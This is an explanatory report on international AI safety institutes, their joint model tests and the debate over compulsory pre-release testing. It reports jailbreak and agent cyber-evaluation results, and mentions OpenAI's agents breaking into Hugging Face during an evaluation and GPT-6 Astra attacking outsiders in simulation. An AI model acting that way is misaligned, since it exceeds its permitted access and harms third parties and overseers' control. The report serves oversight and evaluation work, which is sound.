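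Finally, the institute can disclose the refusal. In September the public learned about the Mythos 5.1 refusal from officials who spoke anonymously to a newspaper, and AISI's director confirmed it only in a letter to an MP. AISI could instead keep a public list of major models, showing when it received each one and whether that was before release, without revealing anything about the models themselves. If an entry were blank at launch, people could ask the developer why without waiting for a leak.

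AISI has reasons to hesitate before publishing the list. It needs the goodwill of the companies it would name, and if a White House request caused a blank entry, the list would publicise a disagreement with Britain's closest ally. A developer might also agree to a token test of a few days to fill its entry, so the list would have to include the length of each test. Adding entries automatically for every company would make the list less awkward for AISI, which would not have to decide each time whether to complain.

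## How do institutes in different countries work together?

AI safety institutes in different countries cooperate mainly on how to test models. Ten governments belong to an international network that compares methods, runs trial tests and writes guidance for evaluators. The network gives its members no access to unreleased models, and no member has to accept another's results. The British and American institutes work more closely together under a separate agreement.

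### How the network developed

The US government announced the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement and seemed likely to join, but in September the US government named Kenya as the final member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

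Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes their institutes and offices as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest ways to reduce them. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the United States became the first chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and sound.

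At a meeting in San Diego a year later, the group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. In a press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year, which probably made the old name awkward. A government that dislikes AI regulation can cooperate on measurement without appearing to support new rules, and the United States was still a member in July 2026.

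So far, the network has mainly produced guidance. In February 2026, its members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled. In July, they met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guide is meant for third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers the choice of tests, the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, elicitation, and record-keeping. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

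Individual members also published advice. The French institute recommends that testers with little time first ask which decision their work will inform, then start with quick tests. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to explain their aims and methods openly but withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak details.

Some members also meet in pairs. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

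### The members and two outsiders

The members' organizations differ greatly. The European AI Office is also a regulator, the French institute is a partnership of existing agencies, and Kenya joined without having an institute. Their sizes are hard to compare because some governments publish budgets and others publish staff numbers, often for different years.

| Member | Body | Legal basis | Size | Tests of unreleased models |
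|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI, in central government | Government decision | About 100 staff (2026) | Yes, by agreement |
| United States | CAISI, in NIST | Government decision | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Yes, by agreement |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Commission decision and the AI Act | More than 125 staff (2025) | None made public |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a state IT agency | Government decision | About 30 staff (late 2025) | None made public |
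| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned (2024) | None made public |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million for its host centre (2022) | None made public |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Government decision | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None made public |
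| France | INESIA, a partnership of four state bodies | Government decision | Uses its partners' staff | None made public |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Government decision | A$29.9 million (2025) | None made public |
| Kenya | A government office | Government mandate | Not published | None made public |
| *India (not a member)* | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a group of universities and research bodies | Government decision | Not published | None made public |
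| *China (not a member)* | China AI Safety and Development Association, an alliance of research bodies | No statute of its own | Not published | None made public |

Only the British and American institutes have publicly reported testing unreleased frontier models, though others may have done so privately. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to work with the Japanese institute on evaluation methods, which is a smaller commitment than giving it access to a model before release.

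A member with few testers of its own can still contribute. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Australia took part in a joint test before it had an institute. It drew on researchers at the national science agency's Data61 and at organisations such as the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence.

India announced its institute in January 2025, after the network's launch, and hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, but it was still not on AISI's list of network members in July 2026. China signed the Bletchley declaration but has never been a member. Its main contact with the United States on AI safety is outside the network. After their presidents met in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according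 to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Neither arrangement requires them to compare test results.

### The three joint tests

The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The institutes tested its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a text. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* states the main lesson of the network's early tests: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

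In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests as safely in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. On average, human markers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

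Results in the other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half the attempts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

The institutes also compared the human markers with a language model that marked the same answers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, but on less than 10% in most languages. When they disagreed, the answer often began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, in response to a prompt about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the tested model explained what the test needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automatic marker accepted this because of the warning, while the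 human marker thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

The third exercise tested agents. All ten members except the United States took part, although the testers used CAISI's version of one set of cyber challenges. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyber-attacks.

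Singapore led the first part, which gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger, closed-weight model passed 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 14–35%. An agent could fail without doing anything harmful, if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not use the tools properly. Human and automatic markers disagreed even more often than before, in 15–41% of cases.

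In the cyber part, AISI, the European AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, varying one setting at a time. The choice of challenges mattered most. In one set-up, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the Intercode set but only 10.5% on the harder Cybench set.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the better model's average score on Intercode by about 39% but had little effect on the other model's results. Removing one tool had no significant effect overall, because the agents usually found a workaround, such as running the missing tool's commands through another tool.

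Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. This result may not apply to newer models such as Mythos Preview, which was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the testing environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

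### Why two institutes can disagree about one model

The British and Japanese institutes could test the same new model and publish different results for several reasons. They might have different checkpoints, or one might test with the safeguards switched off. They might also use different temperatures or tools. Even if all of these were the same, they could still count the same attempts differently.

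In the third joint exercise, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some but not all of its ten attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving such a task on each attempt. An institute that averages the attempts will report a success rate of about 30%. An institute that counts a task as solved if any of ten independent attempts succeeds will report about 97%, because the chance of ten failures is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The first figure shows how reliable the model is, and the second shows whether an attacker who keeps trying could succeed.

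Markers also differ in how they treat unclear cases. In the third exercise, some preferred to choose pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". Suppose an agent clearly passes 70 of 156 tasks and another 20 are unclear. Its pass rate is 58% if the marker passes all 20, but 45% if the marker chooses "not applicable", because those tasks still count towards the total. Since each institute marked its own languages, some of the apparent differences between languages may be differences between markers.

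Chance could also explain some of the gaps. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so a difference of a few points between two languages means very little.

Other disagreements are about what counts as harm. In the second exercise, the Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that this made some prompts invalid as tests of malicious use. In the third exercise, markers were unsure whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Better statistics would not resolve these disagreements, because two institutes could agree on exactly what the model had done and still give it different marks.

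### What a shared method would have to fix

To compare results, two institutes would have to specify the model's version and safeguards, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring them. They would also need to check that each task can be solved in their own testing environment. Both could first mark the same small sample of answers. If one consistently gave lower marks, they could discuss why, or at least report the difference.

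It is less clear whether the institutes should use the same settings for every model. At a high temperature, the better model in the cyber exercise would have looked much weaker than it was. AISI therefore recommends quick trials to find the best settings for each model before the full test. But an institute with more skill or time will then get better performance from the same model, so the results will again differ. The institutes could publish two figures, one from a standard set-up that allows comparison and one from their best attempt at elicitation, which is a better guide to the danger.

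Institutes can share a method without using identical tests. If they all used the same public questions, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and every institute would miss the same weaknesses. The institutes could avoid this by agreeing on how to describe and score tests while still designing some of their own.

### No shared access and no mutual recognition

The network does not give its members joint access to unreleased models. Each government has to reach its own agreement with a developer, and AISI would presumably need the developer's consent before letting the Canadian or Japanese institute use that developer's unreleased model. The institutes mostly avoided this difficulty in their joint tests by using open-weight models. The reports on the second and third tests also conceal which model got which score. This protects the companies, but a hospital or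 bank can't use the scores to choose between the models.

The members also do not formally recognise one another's results. Governments do this in some other fields. American and European regulators, for example, accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories, so manufacturers do not have to repeat them. The AI safety institutes have no common standard for a model to meet.

Mutual recognition would partly answer Nick Clegg's 2024 objection that developers could not meet separate demands in every country. It would also reduce the security risk that each additional group of testers adds. But countries that relied on AISI's results would depend on AISI's access to models, which proved uncertain in September 2026.

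Under their renewed partnership of October 2026, Britain and Canada plan to develop compatible standards that help each country recognise good AI security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership does not commit either country to accept the other's test of a model.

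The two governments also intend to share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most members of the network are not in the alliance. If AISI found something too dangerous to publish, it could probably tell Canada more easily than Japan or Kenya.

### The American and British memorandum

AISI and CAISI have the closest working relationship. On 1 April 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI. The institutes were to develop common approaches, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and explore exchanging staff. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model.

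They soon went further, jointly testing unreleased models in late 2024. The relationship survived changes of government in both countries, and the institutes were still testing together in summer 2026. A wider technology agreement of September 2025 also provided for the institutes to cooperate, although the US government reportedly suspended work on it in December.

The memorandum does not guarantee either institute access to models the other has received. Despite the memorandum, the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI. Since CAISI stopped publishing reports on particular models that summer, outsiders have had much less evidence of what the two institutes share or whether their results agree.

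### Declarations in the autumn of 2026

Twenty-two political leaders called on 21 September 2026 for changes that could affect the institutes' work. They wanted developers to carry out mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation capabilities. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission supported the call, but those of Britain, France, the United States and China did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

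Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing materials. They also recognised that the international network could help make methods and results more comparable.

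If the signatories do this, other countries can more easily see why two tests disagree. But the declaration gives the institutes no new right to examine a model. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves access voluntary. The United States and Google are not on the list of signatories.

On 4 December King Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace, where technology companies and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for AI. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain in control, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech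 giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation said they were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. There is no public sign that the companies offered the institutes any new access at the meeting.

Four days earlier, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, to ratify a global agreement on AI at their Manchester summit in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States, as well as China and India, which do not belong to the network. But in September President Trump told the United Nations that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, so the United States would probably oppose an agreement that required developers to share their models.

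## Would compulsory testing work better?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, order its developer to make changes and fine a company that refuses, powers that the British and American institutes lack. But EU law does not require developers to submit each model to a government test before launch. People who call for compulsory testing may mean that developers should have to give officials access to their models on request, hire an outside evaluator, or wait for approval before launch, and these duties would have quite different effects.

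### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's guidance, a company that knows it is developing such a model must notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the risks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

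Officials normally start by requesting documents and information. If doubts remain about whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which may include the source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and it can restrict the model's availability in Europe.

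The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

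These powers mainly concern models already on the market. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval for each new medicine. The Commission is more like a food regulator, which can order a recall after a product goes on sale.

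### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

The Act contains little detail on how to test a model. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission, although Meta publicly refused in July 2025. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

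Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. After release, the company should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

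The code makes outside testing close to compulsory, but the company chooses the tester, who does not have to work for a government. A developer could meet its commitment with a private evaluation like the one OpenAI arranged for GPT-6 Astra. The code also makes an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, which may matter because few organisations have the necessary skills and secure facilities.

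So far the Commission seems to have relied mostly on talking to developers. Since August 2025 the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their risk assessments, according to the European Commission. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted a model or fined a developer under the new powers. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, for its January 2026 investigation of X's chatbot Grok over sexually explicit fake images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

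Four months is too short a time to show whether these powers work. The dialogues may be productive partly because both sides know the Commission can now use them. But the AI Office may lack the staff to make much use of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In 2025 the whole office, which has many other tasks, had just over 125 people.

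### Compulsory audits in American states

Some American states have started to compel audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to be audited. California's two laws of September 2026 deal with the auditors. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a proposal to make AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private bodies to check developers' safety work.

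No public body decides who is competent to audit the companies that signed the White House Accord. Rules for auditors address this problem, but requiring companies to be audited does not give CAISI or any other government laboratory access to a model.

### What developers and Congress have proposed

Several American developers now say they want compulsory testing. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that frontier models should undergo technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that he wanted a system modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

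Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei said these laws were never enough but "have felt like all that was possible". He thought the evidence had since become undeniable, above all when Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to computer security.

Amodei published a more detailed outline on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. They would have to give evaluators about the same access as employees, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The government could stop the training or deployment of a model whose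 safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that followed all the requirements could still be sued for harm.

The response to this outline was mixed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, agreed with much of it but doubted that Anthropic would campaign for it. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, objected to judging models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of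 approval".

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July. It would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to carry them out, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not do this unless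 the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

Any of these bills would be a sharp change of policy, since the executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out a licensing requirement. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. They may be doing so because they expect the rules to hurt smaller competitors more, or because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model in research on future models, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

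### The British debate

In its reply to an earlier parliamentary report, the British government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But this was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the plan might not have given the institute a right to demand a model.

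In the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees asked for much more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September that British regulators could not test AI systems before release or block the release of dangerous ones. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for prior approval of some high-risk systems and for a single statutory body with power to punish wrongdoing. The Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators that gave evidence, was less critical of existing law. It said that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

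*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI, including the lack of any legal right of access to models and of any power to halt their deployment. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but it also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own system meets them.

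The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. The regulator could then require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release.

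The government has not gone this far. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which described the practices it thought developers most urgently needed, because risks were now appearing while companies were still building their models. AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would develop the practices with industry. It could hardly have announced a legal duty, since that is up to ministers and Parliament. It also had an obvious reason to reassure the companies, because the minister for AI confirmed that same day that AISI was testing the latest models again. The practices could later become formal technical standards, and a future law could refer to them.

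Prime Minister Andy Burnham has sounded more alarmed than AISI, but he is still asking companies to cooperate voluntarily. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems might improve themselves without human direction. One of the four principles he wants other countries to accept is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The release announces a new cabinet committee on AI and mentions a bill on cyber security, but it includes no requirement for companies to submit models for testing.

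| Scheme | Status | Who would examine the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The developer and evaluators it chooses; the AI Office if it decides to | Yes, mainly after release |
| Frontier Act, United States | Introduced in July 2026 | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
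| Amodei's outline | Published on 30 November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed organisations | Yes, during training or at release |
| Human rights committee's bill, Britain | Recommended on 14 September 2026 | A single statutory body | Yes, with prior approval for some systems |
| Business committee's bill, Britain | Recommended on 18 November 2026 | Independent evaluators, under a new regulator | Yes, during training or at release |
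| AISI's best-practice work | Under way since October 2026 | Not specified | No |

### What a legal duty would add

The best reason to make testing compulsory is that a developer that expects a bad result can currently avoid the test. If the law required testing, the developer would have to submit the model or openly break the law. According to InfoCom, Amodei has argued that a single company could put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

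A right of access can still achieve little if the law does not define what it includes. A developer could comply with a general duty to provide access by supplying a model for three days with all its filters on. The law, or rules made under it, would have to specify the checkpoint, the time allowed and the removal of safeguards, and set out which models are covered. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the danger, and a company may learn to build a dangerous model with less.

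Compulsory testing would not automatically make the results public either. The AI Act requires the Commission and anyone who works for it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so an evaluation by the AI Office could stay as secret as one by CAISI. A good law would require the tester to publish a summary by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed. Parliament or Congress could also impose this duty on an institute that tests only by voluntary agreement, provided developers were still willing to take part.

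The power to delay a release would matter most when the tester and the developer disagree. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulation more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator could have asked for another month to investigate. That may not have been right, because OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. Legislators would have to define what evidence justifies a delay and how a company can appeal.

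### What developers give more freely without a law

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up and change. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. AISI was testing unreleased models within about a year of the government announcing its predecessor, and CAISI's agreements let it respond to new capabilities without going back to Congress. Turan quotes Amodei as saying that legislation in Washington might take several years, and by then the models could be far more powerful. Speed is a good reason to start with voluntary access but a weaker reason to stay with it, because lawmakers could now draw on the institutes' three years of experience.

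Developers may also be more candid with a tester who cannot punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the institutes about known weaknesses in their safeguards and let them see how close an attack came to succeeding. If the institutes could impose fines, a company's lawyers would want to review everything its engineers disclosed, and the engineers might be slower to write down their concerns.

Aviation, which Amodei takes as his model, has a partial solution. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and penalises pilots who break the rules, but pilots can report their own mistakes to a separate scheme run by NASA and, in return, are usually protected from penalties for unintentional violations. The Commons business committee's plan for a regulator distinct from AISI could work similarly. But the committee also wants AISI's evidence to inform decisions about which risks are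 acceptable, so developers will want to know whether what they tell AISI could reach the regulator.

Deep technical work is especially hard to compel. A court can order a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's best engineers explain it well or suggest where a tester should look. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI repaired them within one business day, partly because the two teams were already working together. If testing were compulsory, a company might do only what the law required and offer less help than it does now. The law could reduce this risk by setting a minimum for every company and leaving room for companies and testers to agree on further research.

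### The danger of a false certificate

A regulator could also prohibit acceptable models and approve dangerous ones. Suppose it tests 50 models a year, and five of them are dangerous enough to stop. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of the others. The regulator would stop four dangerous models and four or five acceptable ones, so about half of its prohibitions would be mistakes. It would also approve one dangerous model, which customers might then use with less caution than if nobody had approved it.

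AISI would make the same errors giving advice as a licensing body would make on the same evidence. A mistaken warning would harm the developer less than a mistaken refusal, because the developer could dispute the warning and still release the model. A missed danger would do the same harm, but the model would not have official approval. Nobody knows the real error rates of frontier tests, which is a reason for caution about licensing.

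Legislators can limit the damage from a false certificate by avoiding the word "safe" and requiring the regulator to publish what it did not test. They could also keep companies liable for harm, as Amodei proposes, so that approval would not become a defence in court.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, made an early and influential case for compulsion. Its *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, draws on interviews with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations. It argues that the tests cannot establish whether a model is safe for the public. A company can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit it. It can also change the model afterwards, a "bait-and-switch" in which a safety institute tests one version and the public uses another. Even a perfect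 test of a model would reveal little about the risk of a product built on it, because that risk depends on who uses the product and for what.

The institute also criticised the voluntary system because three of the four main developers had not given AISI the access it requested, and testers who did get access could usually only send prompts. The institute wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators the right to see models, training data and documents, and the power to block a release. It thought testing had little meaning without such powers.

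Some of this criticism is out of date. AISI and CAISI have since received models with reduced safeguards and information about classifiers, and companies have fixed many faults that the institutes found, so it is hard to argue that testing is meaningless without the power to block a release. But the complaint about selective access looked stronger after Mythos 5.1 than it had for two years.

The argument seems to contradict itself. If the tests are too weak to show that a model is safe, a regulator who relies on them to approve models will often be wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute answers that good tests come after the legal power. Medicines regulators could make companies produce better evidence because no drug could go on sale without it. As long as companies choose the evidence, they will mostly measure performance and risks to their own reputations.

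One argument against licensing is that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes this argument on the grounds that safety tests draw on knowledge of past mistakes, and compares today's models with the aeroplanes of the 1920s. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes use different tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

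The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against making AISI a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The think tank still supports a narrow bill on frontier AI that would leave technical details to later rules. The Commons committee reached a similar position two and a half years after the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper, favouring strong powers for a regulator and none for AISI.

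Tests can provide evidence that a model is dangerous but not proof that it is safe, and part of the disagreement disappears if the law requires no more than that. A regulator with the power to stop a model after a clear demonstration of danger could use the tests that exist now, while a licence that requires proof of safety would need tests that nobody has. The Frontier Act is closer to the first design, and the human rights committee's prior approval is closer to the second. Under the first design, however, a dangerous model would go on sale if nobody had managed to demonstrate the danger.

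### What would remain difficult

Making tests compulsory would not provide the staff to run them. Suppose a law covered 40 models a year and allowed 20 working days to test each one. That would be 800 days of work for one team, or nearly four teams working all year if the models arrived at regular intervals. But models arrive irregularly, and on 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI released three between them. The regulator would have to keep spare staff, shorten the tests or make companies wait, and a company with a finished model would press for shorter tests.

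The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year, and suggested that a levy on industry could pay for it. AISI might be able to afford this after its recent budget increases, but CAISI, with $10 million a year, could not. Licensed private evaluators could do some of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that AISI help set the requirements for such firms and that Britain's national accreditation body certify them. These firms would compete for the same few specialists, however, and a shortage of qualified people would also let a company use the exception in the European code.

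Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by staff, theft and harmful actions by AI systems as risks that arise inside companies before the public has access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A law that applied only once a company was ready to sell a model would not have covered this, and the AI Act probably has the same gap for a model that a company uses only for its own research. Both Amodei's outline and the Commons committee's plan would cover training and internal use. Regulators would then need to know what a company is doing on its own computers from week to week, which is far more intrusive than a test before launch.

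Updates after release would also complicate compulsory testing. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, note the technology sector's objection that AI is never released in a final version because developers keep changing it. The Commons committee would require a new assessment after a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use. Someone would have to decide which changes are material, and the developer would usually know about them first.

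A government's power over foreign developers depends on how much they want to sell in its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and few large developers would give up so many customers. But some have kept particular products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. Britain, with nearly 70 million people, is a smaller market than the EU, and American export controls could hinder testing there even if it were compulsory.

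Mythos 5.1 is a hard case for any such law, because Anthropic did not at first offer it in Britain or the EU. A duty that applies to models on the market would not have covered it, even though an attacker who stole it could have used it against European networks. To cover such a model, Britain or the EU would have to claim the right to test a model that was not sold there, and could threaten the company with little except the loss of its other sales. The US government could impose the duty directly on the most important American developers, but could not use it to inspect an unreleased model in China.
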